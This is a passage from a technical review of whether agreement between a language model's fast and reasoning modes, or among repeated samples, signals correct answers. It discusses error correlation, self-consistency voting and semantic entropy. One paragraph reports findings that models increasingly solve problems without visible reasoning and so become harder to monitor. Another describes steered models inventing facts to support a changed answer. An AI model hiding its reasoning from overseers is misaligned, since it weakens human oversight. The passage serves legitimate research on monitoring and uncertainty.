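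The effective number measures how precise an average is, not how likely a majority vote is to be right. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) make this point about their own figures in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They asked language models to judge which of two responses was better. Ten judges with a mean error correlation of 0.21 had an effective number of about 3.5 independent judges. On a smaller set of the same comparisons, three of the strongest models had an effective number of only 1.4, but their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. A mixed group of eleven had a higher effective number, 3.8, but its majority vote was right slightly less often, 91.5% of the time.

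### Voting and Condorcet's jury theorem

The classical argument for majority voting is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters choose independently between two options, and each is right with the same probability above one half, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as the group grows. When each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time in a group of three and about 98% of the time in a group of 101. By this reasoning, even a modestly accurate model could give almost perfect answers to yes/no questions if each question were asked enough times and the majority answer taken.

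Adding votes does not always make the majority more reliable when voters share causes of error. *Odds Law* (2026) treats votes as independent once a common factor is fixed, such as the question or the evidence they all saw. If that factor never pushes the voters' accuracy below one half, the majority of a large group is still almost certain to be right. Where it does, extra votes make the wrong answer more likely to win.

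Statistics based on pairs of answers, including the effective number of sources, cannot determine how often the majority of many samples would be right. For example, hypothetical model A has a 95% chance of being right on half of a set of yes/no questions and a 55% chance on the rest. Hypothetical model B has an 85% chance on four fifths of them and a 35% chance on the rest. Both are right 75% of the time overall, and in both, the errors of two samples have a correlation of 0.21. Two samples from either model agree on 70.5% of questions and are right in 85% of those cases. Yet the majority of a very large number of samples would be right on every question for model A and on only 80% for model B.

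Unanimity can become weaker evidence of correctness as the number of samples grows. Suppose each of a model's samples has an 80% chance of being right on three quarters of yes/no questions and is always wrong on the rest. Two matching samples are then right 63% of the time, but ten matching samples are right only 24% of the time. This is because ten right answers in a row are uncommon at 80% accuracy, while ten identical wrong answers are guaranteed on the remaining questions. These numbers are extreme, but the same reversal can happen whenever a model repeats some of its errors more reliably than its correct answers.

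When there are more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half of the votes if the wrong votes are spread across several answers. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, measured how much this helps on 500 mathematics problems, each of which a small Llama model had answered 256 times. More than half of the samples were right on only 20% of the problems, but the right answer was the most common one on 45%. Voting over more samples could not raise accuracy above 45%, because more samples only show more reliably which answer the model gives most often.

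### Independent on one question, correlated across many

Samples from separate runs of a model are independent in the sense that, once the question is fixed, the random choices in one run don't affect the next. Nowak (2025) assumes this in *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs*. For a yes/no prompt x, each call gives a positive answer with probability p(x), and the "self-consistency error" is the smaller of p(x) and 1 − p(x), the chance that a new response differs from the model's usual one. With enough calls, this error can be estimated to any desired precision, but its definition doesn't involve the correct answer.

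Across a set of questions, the same samples are correlated. Let p now be the chance that one sample is correct, which differs from question to question. Two samples are both correct on a given question with probability p². Averaged over the questions, this is

E[p²] = (E[p])² + Var(p).

If correctness were independent across questions, the probability that two samples are both correct would be (E[p])², where p is the model's probability of answering a given question correctly. The actual probability is E[p²], so the covariance is Var(p), and dividing it by E[p](1 − E[p]) gives the correlation. A wrong sample suggests that the question is hard for this model, so a second sample is likely to be wrong too, even though neither run affected the other. Bay and Yearick found a correlation of 0.41 to 0.61 across questions in their main data, but almost no dependence between runs on a fixed question.

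Confusing the two senses can lead to a wrong conclusion about how much a second answer tells us. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) starts from the observation that a model makes the same systematic mistakes whatever the random seed, and notes that a correlation of 0.3 would reduce eight attempts to 2.6 effective votes. Nitarach estimated the correlation for each of 19 sets of attempts at competition mathematics problems, got a negative number every time, and concluded that different prompts had no correlation left to remove. But the formula compares the votes on a problem with the average of those same votes. For N attempts with some right and some wrong, it always gives −1/(N − 1), which is −0.5 for three attempts and −0.14 for eight. The estimates therefore do not show whether the model tends to fail on the same problems. Nitarach's competition scores, which are separate evidence,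 do show that the alternative prompts brought no reliable improvement.

### What changing mode can add

Engineers worked out the corresponding result for two different methods while studying software for aircraft and nuclear plants, where they hoped that versions of a program written by separate teams would rarely fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed that even versions written independently tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder for everyone. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, illustrate this with an invented population of programs that fail on 0.58% of inputs on average. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0034% of inputs. Instead, they fail together on 0.37%, over a hundred times more often, because all the failures fall on a few difficult inputs.

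Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods, so that an input can be hard for one and easy for the other. Their result carries over directly to the modes of a language model. If the fast and deliberate modes have chances pF and pD of being right on a question, and their runs are separate, then

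r₁₁ = E[pF] E[pD] + Cov(pF, pD)
r₀₀ = (1 − E[pF]) (1 − E[pD]) + Cov(pF, pD).

Taking the second answer from the other mode, instead of sampling the same mode again, replaces Var(p) with Cov(pF, pD). Unlike the variance, the covariance can be negative, if one mode is strong where the other is weak. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini doubted that anyone could justify assuming this in a real system. A positive covariance would still be an improvement if it were smaller than the variance.

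Suppose the deliberate mode has a 90% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 30% chance on the other half. The table compares possible second answers, assuming a collision rate of 0.2 in every case.

| Second answer | Its chances on the two halves | Covariance | Both wrong | Modes or samples agree | Correct when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another deliberate sample | 90%, 30% | 0.09 | 25% | 50% | 90% |
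| Fast mode, equally good on both halves | 60%, 60% | 0 | 16% | 39% | 92% |
| Fast mode, with the opposite strengths | 30%, 90% | −0.09 | 7% | 28% | 95% |
| Fast mode, weak on both halves | 20%, 20% | 0 | 32% | 18% | 65% |

A fast mode with the same strengths as the deliberate mode would give the same results as the first row, so an answer isn't a better second opinion just because it was written without reasoning. The two modes need to find different questions hard. Even then, the gain in this example is modest. When the modes have opposite strengths, an agreed answer is correct 95% of the time instead of 90%, but the modes agree on only just over a quarter of the questions.

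The last row shows why low correlation alone isn't enough reason to choose a second source. The weak fast mode's errors are uncorrelated with the deliberate mode's, but agreement between the two raises the probability of a correct answer only from 60% to 65%. When errors are independent, agreement multiplies the odds of a correct answer by pF / (c(1 − pF)), which is 7.5 for a fast mode that is right 60% of the time and only 1.25 for one that is right 20% of the time. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini similarly warn engineers that a pair of programs from two very different methods can fail together more often than two programs from the better method.

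The table follows a general rule. The answers in a mixed pair, one from each mode, are both wrong less often than the average for a fast pair and a deliberate pair. The gap is half the mean squared difference between pF and pD, so it disappears only when the two are equal on every question. But a poor fast mode makes that average worse, so a mixed pair can beat it and still do worse than two deliberate samples.

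The covariance depends only on whether answers are right, so it misses one way that changing mode could help. Suppose the fast mode always answers a question with "Sydney" and the deliberate mode always answers "Melbourne", and both are wrong. More samples from either mode would repeat its mistake, but one sample from each would differ, showing that at least one answer was wrong.

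## Do the fast and deliberate modes make different mistakes?

Wang and colleagues measured how often the fast and deliberate modes are wrong on the same questions. They tested five Qwen3 models in both modes on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers. Qwen3-32B graded the replies and counted "I don't know" as wrong.

The first four columns of results in the table are theirs. The last two do not appear in their paper but follow from the other four. The correlation of correctness is

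(r₁₁r₀₀ − r₀₁r₁₀) / √(F(1 − F) D(1 − D)),

where F and D are the accuracies of the fast and deliberate modes.

| Model size (billions of weights) | Right in both modes (r₁₁) | Corrected by reasoning (r₀₁) | Spoiled by reasoning (r₁₀) | Wrong in both modes (r₀₀) | Correlation of correctness | Deliberate errors that are also fast errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 19.32% | 12.32% | 5.38% | 62.98% | 0.57 | 92% |
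| 4 | 33.96% | 12.15% | 5.83% | 48.06% | 0.64 | 89% |
| 8 | 44.68% | 11.74% | 7.50% | 36.08% | 0.62 | 83% |
| 14 | 52.36% | 10.45% | 6.75% | 30.43% | 0.64 | 82% |
| 32 | 54.92% | 10.22% | 6.27% | 28.60% | 0.65 | 82% |

Switching reasoning on raised the 8B model's accuracy only from 52.2% to 56.4%, because it corrected 11.74% of the answers but changed another 7.50% from right to wrong.

Someone who always knew which mode to trust would get 63.9% of the questions right with the 8B model. Wang and colleagues tried three ways of training a system to choose a mode for each question, but with the 8B model all three did slightly worse on TriviaQA than always reasoning.

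### When reasoning spoils a right answer

One of the questions was which country administers Christmas Island. The fast mode correctly answered Australia. The deliberate mode confused the island with British territories while reasoning and answered the United Kingdom.

Wang and colleagues call this thinking-induced hallucination. They argue that a model can often work out the answer to a mathematics problem from the problem itself, but has to recall the answer to a trivia question. When its memory is weak, more reasoning adds no evidence and gives it more chances to bring in a related but wrong fact. Reasoning that spoiled a correct answer often contained phrases such as "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure". Wang and colleagues don't report how often these phrases appear when reasoning corrects an answer, so they may indicate uncertainty in general rather than harm.

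Some of the 7.50% is probably chance, because a second deliberate answer would also be wrong on some questions that the first got right. To build their training data, the authors sampled six answers per mode to each of 76,523 other TriviaQA questions. For the 8B model, they kept questions on which the fast mode was right at least 50 percentage points more often than the deliberate mode, or the deliberate mode at least 70 points more often than the fast one. Only 7.5% of the 76,523 questions met either threshold, which gives a rough idea of how many clearly favour one mode. By comparison, one fast and one deliberate answer differed in correctness on 19.2% of the test questions. The thresholds also exclude smaller real differences, so the two figures don't show exactly how much is chance.

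Wang and colleagues used the selected questions to train the models with MARGO, which builds on a common kind of reinforcement learning. The model answers each question several times, and training favours answers that score above the group's average. Normally, all the answers in a group come from the deliberate mode, but MARGO uses six deliberate answers and two fast ones. Suppose the deliberate mode is right 40% of the time on a question and the fast mode 80%. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected average is 0.4 in an all-deliberate group and 0.5 in the mixed group. A right deliberate answer then beats the average by 0.5 instead of 0.6, and a wrong one falls short by 0.5 instead of 0.4.

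Across six sets of factual questions, MARGO raised the deliberate mode's average accuracy from 22.8% to 25.5% for the 4B model and from 27.6% to 29.6% for the 8B model. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions reached only 23.3% and 27.9%. MARGO did not reduce average accuracy on competition mathematics. On the three question sets checked for this, it reduced the share of answers that the 4B model's reasoning changed from right to wrong. The gain in accuracy almost disappeared when the training questions were chosen at random.

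It is less clear why the method works. Because the prompt fixes the mode, lowering the scores of all deliberate answers to a question by the same amount doesn't, on average, change which of them the training favours. The benefit may instead come from training both modes together, or from the way the method rescales the scores within each group. The paper includes no test of a version that trained both modes but compared each answer only with others from its own mode, which would have helped to settle this.

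If such training works as intended, it also changes what disagreement indicates. It removes the deliberate mode's errors on questions that the fast mode gets right, so the fast mode shares a larger proportion of the errors that remain.

### What the overlap implies for agreement

The 8B model's fast answer is wrong 83% of the time when its deliberate answer is wrong, but only 21% of the time when its deliberate answer is right. The correlation between the two modes' errors is 0.62, slightly above the range of 0.41 to 0.61 that Bay and Yearick report for repeated samples on mathematics problems. The models and tasks differ, but these figures give no evidence that changing mode makes the second answer close to independent of the first.

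How much to trust an answer when the two modes agree also depends on the collision rate, which Wang and colleagues do not report. The table applies the earlier formulas to their 8B results at three assumed collision rates. For comparison, the deliberate answer is right 56% of the time overall.

| Assumed collision rate | Modes agree | Correct when they agree | Deliberate answer correct when they disagree | AUROC |
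|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 52% | 86% | 24% | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 63% | 71% | 31% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 81% | 55% | 61% | 0.48 |

Disagreement could therefore be a good warning signal or a useless one under the same accuracy figures. If the two modes gave matching answers every time both were wrong (a collision rate of 1), the deliberate answer would be right slightly more often when the modes disagreed than when they agreed. A rate that high is unlikely on open-ended trivia. The "wrong in both" group also includes questions on which both modes said "I don't know", and nobody would take those matching replies as confirmation of an answer.

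The study also has no same-mode control, in which the deliberate mode answers each question twice. It therefore can't show whether disagreement with a fast answer is a better sign of error than disagreement with a second deliberate answer.

### Reasoning in the fast mode

The two modes could make some of the same mistakes partly because the fast mode also reasons. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen3-8B's no-think setting with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model with no separate reasoning mode. Qwen3's fast answers averaged 958 tokens on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 703 for the older model. On the 2024 AIME, they averaged 4,062 tokens, compared with 1,729. Qwen3's fast answers to MATH500 also used words such as "wait" and "hmm" 646 times in total, while the older model's answers never used them.

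A judge model found reasoning in the visible text of at least 92% of fast answers from three Qwen3 models. But the prompt in the paper's example asks the model to reason step by step, so some visible reasoning is expected. The deliberate mode also used about 130 times as many hesitation words as the fast mode on MATH500, so switching modes has a large effect.

A training experiment in the same paper gives stronger evidence of leakage between the modes, because training on long reasoning also made the no-think answers longer and more accurate. The experiment compared two copies of a model, each trained on 80,000 examples. One copy's examples contained only direct answers, while the other's mixed direct answers with long reasoning. On MATH500, the first copy's answers averaged 430 tokens and were right 53% of the time. The second copy's answers in no-think mode averaged 2,971 tokens and were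 right 77% of the time.

A follow-up, *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), tested whether shared weights contribute to the leakage. It gave each mode its own copy of every layer's feed-forward block, which holds a large part of the layer's weights. The modes still shared the attention weights, which carry information between tokens. With a 4B model on the 2024 AIME, fast answers averaged 0.35 hesitation words and 4,101 tokens, compared with 6.0 and 8,665 after ordinary training on the same data. Fast-mode accuracy was 45%, up from 35%. These results suggest that shared weights cause some of the leakage, but fast answers that average about 4,000 tokens are still far from direct.

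Both papers mainly tested mathematics and science, where a model can write out steps. A fast answer on TriviaQA can be a single name, so leaked reasoning probably explains little of the overlap there.

### Answers settled before the reasoning starts

A model may also settle on an answer before it writes any reasoning, in which case the deliberate mode often repeats the fast answer. Datta and colleagues forced models to answer at successive points in their reasoning and counted the questions on which the answer never changed. Across several Qwen3 and GPT-OSS models, the answer stayed the same on 50–68% of multiple-choice questions but only 8–31% of mathematics problems with numerical answers. When the task was to choose a software tool, it stayed the same at least 87% of the time. The first and last answers must agree at least this often, because these figures exclude questions on which the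 answer changed and then changed back.

*Reasoning Theater* found a similar contrast between easier and harder multiple-choice questions. It trained probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to predict the final answer from part of the reasoning. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probes were highly accurate from the start for both DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, they started near chance and improved as the reasoning progressed. With smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, the probes were less accurate early on, even on MMLU-Redux, possibly because smaller models recall fewer answers directly and have to work more of them out.

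A probe that predicts a model's answer may be detecting features of the question that tend to lead to that answer, rather than a choice the model has already made. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, used probes and also changed the models' internal activity. They tested five older models without a hybrid switch on questions with two possible answers. Before the models did any reasoning, the probes predicted the final answer with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on two tasks, spotting anachronisms and judging whether behaviour is acceptable. On logical deduction, where reasoning generally helped most, the AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.88.

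Cox and colleagues then added the direction found by the probe to the network's activity while the model was reasoning. This often reversed the answer, and more often than a random change of the same size did. Some models invented facts to support the new answer. For example, one model that had correctly judged a sentence about Lionel Messi began to describe him as a basketball player. If a false initial belief has the same effect, written reasoning will support the fast answer's mistake instead of exposing it. But the procedure rarely changed the answer in a reasoning model they tested, so the mechanism may be weaker in models like Qwen3.

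Reasoning can still change a model's early answer. In the older models, replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But replacing it with reasoning for the opposite answer changed more than half of the answers about anachronisms in every model. The experiment used only questions that the models had originally answered correctly, so it doesn't measure how often good reasoning would correct a wrong answer.

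Models are also quickly getting better at solving problems without written reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the institute's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved competition mathematics problems that take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working, according to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 (*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, 2026). The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. Such a model may do a long calculation inside the network before it gives a fast answer. That would make the fast mode more accurate, but its errors could also become more like those of the deliberate mode if both use the same method.

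### Blind spots that reasoning leaves in place

Models make some errors because they don't apply a check they are capable of, and reasoning may not prompt them to apply it. *Trust, but Don't Verify* gave models several conflicting estimates of a quantity, one of them with impossible statistics attached. In one test, an analyst claimed that 49% of customers stayed with a company and gave a confidence interval of 48.97% to 49.03%, far too narrow for the sample size. When asked to review only this kind of claim, all six models identified the specific flaw at least 95% of the time. When the claim appeared alongside three other sources, the five models whose reasoning was visible questioned the statistic in only 12–29% of their reasoning traces. In two other subject areas, they did so in less than 7%.

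Even noticing the problem often made little difference. In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval suspicious but still estimated 52–55%, although the other sources averaged about 82%. A fast answer that also trusted the analyst would be close to that estimate.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, compared models with and without reasoning in small simulated worlds where software can check every claim. In the grid-based world, Claude Opus 4.6 hallucinated on 5.9% of questions without reasoning and 6.4% with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 the rates were 7.2% and 7.7%. Although the totals barely changed, reasoning reduced Opus's errors in reading what was directly visible from 3.7% to 1.7% and increased its errors in predicting the effects of events such as fires and floods from 20.1% to 25.2%. So on at least 5.1% of those prediction questions, the fast answer must have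 been right and the deliberate one wrong. Prediction was a weakness in both modes, but overall rates can't show how many individual errors the modes share.

### When reasoning computes something new

On many mathematics problems, the model can't reach the answer without written reasoning, so the fast answer isn't an early version of the deliberate one. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) replaced models' finished reasoning with meaningless filler and made them answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points for four models on MATH500, and by 82 points for Qwen3-32B on the 2024 AIME. Larger models solved more problems without their reasoning, but the share of problems that required it did not shrink. Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning changed accuracy by less than five points. When the model answered, it was mostly picking out an answer that the text already contained, so it had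 done the calculation while writing.

Reasoning also helps on difficult multiple-choice questions. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (Carlon, Ginis and Algaba, 2026), Qwen3-14B got 50.4% right without reasoning on a sample from MMLU-Pro, a harder test with up to ten options per question. Accuracy rose to 60.0% with up to 512 tokens of reasoning, 70.8% with 2,048 and 76.6% with 8,192. The content of the reasoning mattered as well as its length, since replacing it with equally long reasoning from another question lowered accuracy by 17.8 points on average across the lengths tested.

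### Recalling facts and deriving answers

Wang and colleagues' study of the five Qwen3 models also covers two more sets of factual questions (NQ_Open and PopQA) and a set of school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The table gives the 8B model's results, with the last three columns again calculated from the published shares.

| Question set | Fast accuracy | Deliberate accuracy | Correlation of correctness | Deliberate errors that are also fast errors | Deliberate mode is right when only one mode is |
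|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 52% | 56% | 0.62 | 83% | 61% |
| NQ_Open | 39% | 40% | 0.63 | 86% | 54% |
| PopQA | 22% | 25% | 0.68 | 94% | 61% |
| GSM8K | 90% | 95% | 0.54 | 82% | 87% |

The fast mode shares 82% of the deliberate mode's errors on GSM8K, almost the same as on TriviaQA, so the overlap isn't limited to factual questions. The two kinds of question differ more when only one mode is right. The deliberate mode is right in 87% of such cases on GSM8K, but in only about half on NQ_Open.

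Disagreement can still be a good warning of error on school mathematics. If the collision rate were 0.2 on both sets, the signal would have an AUROC of 0.89 on GSM8K and 0.81 on TriviaQA. The fast mode gets 90% of the GSM8K problems right, so it usually matches the deliberate answer when that answer is correct. That accuracy may depend on reasoning leaking into the fast mode.

On harder mathematics, the fast mode is too weak to do this. In the same study, Qwen3-8B averaged 29% on the 2024 AIME in fast mode and 76% in deliberate mode. Fast answers can therefore match at most 38% of the correct deliberate answers. Even if the two modes never gave the same wrong answer, the AUROC of disagreement as a signal of error could not exceed 0.69.

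Agreement on a hard problem, though rare, could still be strong evidence that the answer is correct. If the deliberate mode slips late in a long calculation, it is unlikely to reach the same number as a wrong fast answer, although both modes could misread the problem in the same way. But a false fact stored in the weights can easily lead both modes to the same wrong answer.

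## How well does agreement among repeated samples predict correctness?

Another way to check a model's answer is to ask the same question repeatedly in the same mode and count how often the answers agree. Researchers have studied this method far more than disagreement between modes, so it is the baseline that comparing modes has to outperform.

### From a vote to a confidence score

Self-consistency began as a way to make answers more accurate. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) showed a model a few worked examples, sampled 40 chains of reasoning for each new question and took the most common final answer. With Google's PaLM (540 billion weights), this raised accuracy on the GSM8K school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%.

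The method works best when correct reasoning leads to one answer and mistakes lead to many different ones. In one problem, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model must find the distance between the stops. When PaLM always picked the most likely next token, it did not subtract the last 15 miles and answered 40 miles. Two of its random samples reached the correct answer of 25 miles through different reasoning.

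The same paper reported that PaLM was right more often on questions where more samples agreed, and proposed low agreement as a sign that a model is unsure. Developers have since used agreement to decide when a system should decline to answer or pass a question to a larger model. But a vote with less agreement can be more likely to be right. *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) gives an example with 20 samples, eight of them right, and a vote among nine chosen at random. The right answer wins 97.8% of the time if the 12 wrong samples all differ, but only 20.5% of the time if they all match. The most common answer has a 40% share in the first case and 60% in the second, so here the wrong answer gets the higher confidence score.

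*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) extended the idea to longer texts. GPT-3 wrote 238 encyclopedia-style articles, mostly about people, and human graders found 73% of the sentences at least partly false. The researchers then sampled 20 more articles on each subject and asked ChatGPT whether each one supported a given sentence in the original. A sentence that few samples supported got a high hallucination score. Averaged over each article, these scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the human grades, compared with 0.58 for the best score based on GPT-3's token probabilities. Checking against a real Wikipedia paragraph instead of the samples raised the correlation to 0.86, probably because some false claims also appeared in the samples.

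Semantic entropy measures how widely a model's answers spread over different meanings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, sample several answers, group those that entail each other, add up the probabilities in each group and calculate

SE = −∑ p(c) ln p(c),

where p(c) is the probability of meaning c. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. Treating these as three different answers gives an entropy of 0.35 + 0.37 + 0.23, or about 0.94 after rounding. Merging the first two leaves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.09 + 0.23, or about 0.33. The model is much less uncertain about the capital than about how to phrase it.

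With ten samples per question from OPT, an early open model, semantic entropy predicted correctness on TriviaQA with an AUROC of 0.83. Counting the different meanings among the samples did almost as well, at 0.79, because OPT's samples had an average of 3.9 different meanings when it was wrong and 1.9 when it was right.

### What the majority share leaves out

The share of samples that give the most common answer does not reflect how the other samples are distributed. *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency* (Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2025) compares this share with two measures that use more of the distribution. One is the gap between the shares of the two most common answers. The other is 1 − H/ln k, where H is the entropy of the answers and k is the number of different answers. The table applies all three measures to the paper's example of ten possible answers.

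| How the samples split | Majority share | Gap between top two | Entropy-based confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 49%, and 1% spread over eight others | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| 50%, and 50% spread over nine others | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.22 |

The majority share is the same in both cases, but the gap between the top two answers and the entropy rank the cases in opposite orders. In the first case, the gap is tiny because the top two answers almost tie, which suggests more doubt, while the entropy is low because there are only two serious candidates, which suggests less. The full distribution therefore contains more information than the majority share, but reducing it to a single score still requires choosing which kind of doubt matters.

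Lyu and colleagues tested the measures on 11 models and nine sets of reasoning questions, with 40 samples per question. They evaluated each measure with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and the outcome (lower is better). For GPT-4, the gap scored 0.114, entropy 0.116 and the majority share 0.119. The confidence GPT-4 gave when asked for a percentage scored 0.181. For most of the open models, the majority share did best. The choice of measure therefore matters much less than whether one samples at all. The scores usually stopped improving after 15 to 20 samples, and three to five gave much of the benefit.

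### An audit of 265,000 samples

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) tested agreement on harder questions. As a course assignment, 53 people ran models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family on four-option science questions from GPQA Diamond and mathematics problems from AIME. Each person compared two models, or two ways of prompting one model, and drew 50 samples per question in each condition. This produced 5,300 sets of samples on 394 different questions.

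For each set of samples, Ding recorded the share that gave the most common answer and whether that answer was right. The Spearman correlation measures how well the ranking by agreement matches the ranking by correctness, from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (a perfect match), with 0 meaning no relationship. It ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across the 12 combinations of test and condition. All 12 correlations stayed clearly above zero when Ding allowed for multiple comparisons and for the fact that runners shared questions.

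The table shows results for the three models when they were not asked to write out their reasoning. One group tested GPT-4.1 and mini on the same questions, and a different group tested nano.

| Model | Average agreement, GPQA | Majority answer right, GPQA | Sets with at least 80% agreement, GPQA | Wrong among those sets | Correlation, GPQA | Correlation, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 40% | 50% | 50% | 0.21 | 0.47 |
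| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 52% | 62% | 36% | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 77% | 48% | 0.20 | 0.31 |

GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, gave the most consistent answers but was no more accurate than mini. On GPQA, it reached 80% agreement on more than three quarters of the sets, and its majority answer was right in 52% of those. The figures imply that it was right in about 35% of the remaining sets, and that the corresponding accuracies for mini were about 64% and 32%. Using the 80% threshold to predict errors gives an AUROC of about 0.65 for mini and 0.56 for GPT-4.1.

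Agreement predicted correctness better on AIME than on GPQA for all three models. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so two wrong answers are less likely to match than on GPQA, where each question has four options.

Ding suggests that further training after a model has first learned to predict text may make it concentrate on one answer without making it more accurate. Lyu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The majority share's Brier score for Olmo-7B, an open model, worsened from 0.202 to 0.239 after training to follow instructions, and to 0.268 after further training on human preferences. But the Brier score also depends on accuracy, so these figures don't isolate a change in confidence.

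The runners wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions. Ding therefore repeated the comparison on 48 GPQA questions with recorded versions and a single prompt. GPT-4.1 again had higher average agreement than mini, 89% to 82%, and both were right on 48% of the questions. The sample was too small to confirm the difference in correlation.

The audit is also limited because Ding chose the main comparisons after seeing earlier analyses, and because some GPQA questions may have wrong answer keys. The GPT-4.1 models date from April 2025 and had no special training in long reasoning, so their error rates shouldn't be applied directly to current hybrid models.

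### Why the same confident errors return

Random sampling alone can't explain GPT-4.1's confident errors on GPQA. A question counts as confidently wrong for a runner if at least 80% of that runner's samples agreed and no more than 30% were correct. Of the questions, 28% were confidently wrong for every runner who tested them, and 50% for at least one. Only about two or three runners tested each question per condition, but they used different prompts and still got the same errors.

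Part of the agreement may come from the order of the options rather than their content. Ding gave mini and GPT-4.1 the same 48 GPQA questions with the options in the original order and in two random orders, drawing 50 samples each time. Mini's majority answer had the same content in all three orders on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Both models chose option D only about 15% of the time, although D was correct on a quarter of the questions. A model's 50 samples can therefore agree because the model avoids D, whatever that option contains.

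Accuracy also fell after shuffling, from 50% to 29% for mini and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1. A bias against answering D can't easily explain this, because the right answers were spread evenly over the four letters before the shuffle and should have stayed roughly even afterward. The confidence intervals overlap, so some of the fall may be chance.

Ding also ran an exploratory check on three Claude models from Anthropic, with ten samples on each of 48 GPQA questions. Opus 4.7, the largest, had an average agreement of 94%. On 88% of the questions, at least eight of its ten samples gave the same answer. It was wrong on 36% of those, compared with 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and 43% for Haiku 4.5. Sonnet was also more accurate than Opus overall, at 63% to 58%, a difference of only two or three questions. Ding couldn't control the sampling temperature, which sets how random the samples are, or prevent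 the models from reasoning internally.

The comparison between companies gives rough estimates of the collision rate, meaning how often two wrong answers match, which the studies of mode overlap described earlier did not provide. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, their majority answers matched on 10 of 15 questions (67%) for Haiku, 10 of 14 (71%) for Sonnet and 6 of 12 (50%) for Opus. The match rates expected by chance, given how often each model chose each wrong option, were 31%, 38% and 27%. The excess was statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. Two modes of one model probably make the same mistakes at least as often as models from different companies do on the same kind of question.

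### Errors that every sample repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the extreme case, in which all of a model's samples agree but its answer is wrong. They first record the answer the model gives when it always picks the most likely token, then draw 15 random samples. They call a wrong first answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples have the same meaning, and an inconsistent error otherwise.

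They tested several ways of detecting errors on TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. For each kind of error, they built a test set that mixed errors of that kind with correct answers. The table gives the range of AUROC across four models and both question sets.

| Signal | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
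| Model's probability that its own answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy fails here almost by definition. If all the wrong answers in the test have perfect agreement, a correct answer can at best tie with them, and one that varies between samples will look less reliable. The drop in the other rows is more informative because those signals don't depend on comparing samples. Even the model's internal activity distinguishes these errors less well from knowledge.

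Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion weights. Inconsistent errors were much rarer in the larger models, while self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of all errors. As models become more accurate, agreement could therefore become worse at identifying their remaining mistakes.

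Tan and colleagues addressed this by adding a classifier trained on a second model's internal activity as it reads the answer, which raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors to 0.81–0.93. They used a second model because models rarely shared such errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Ding's much higher rates of matching are compatible with this figure, because Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong, on a test with just three wrong options, while Tan and colleagues included questions that Llama answered correctly.

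### When voting makes the answer worse

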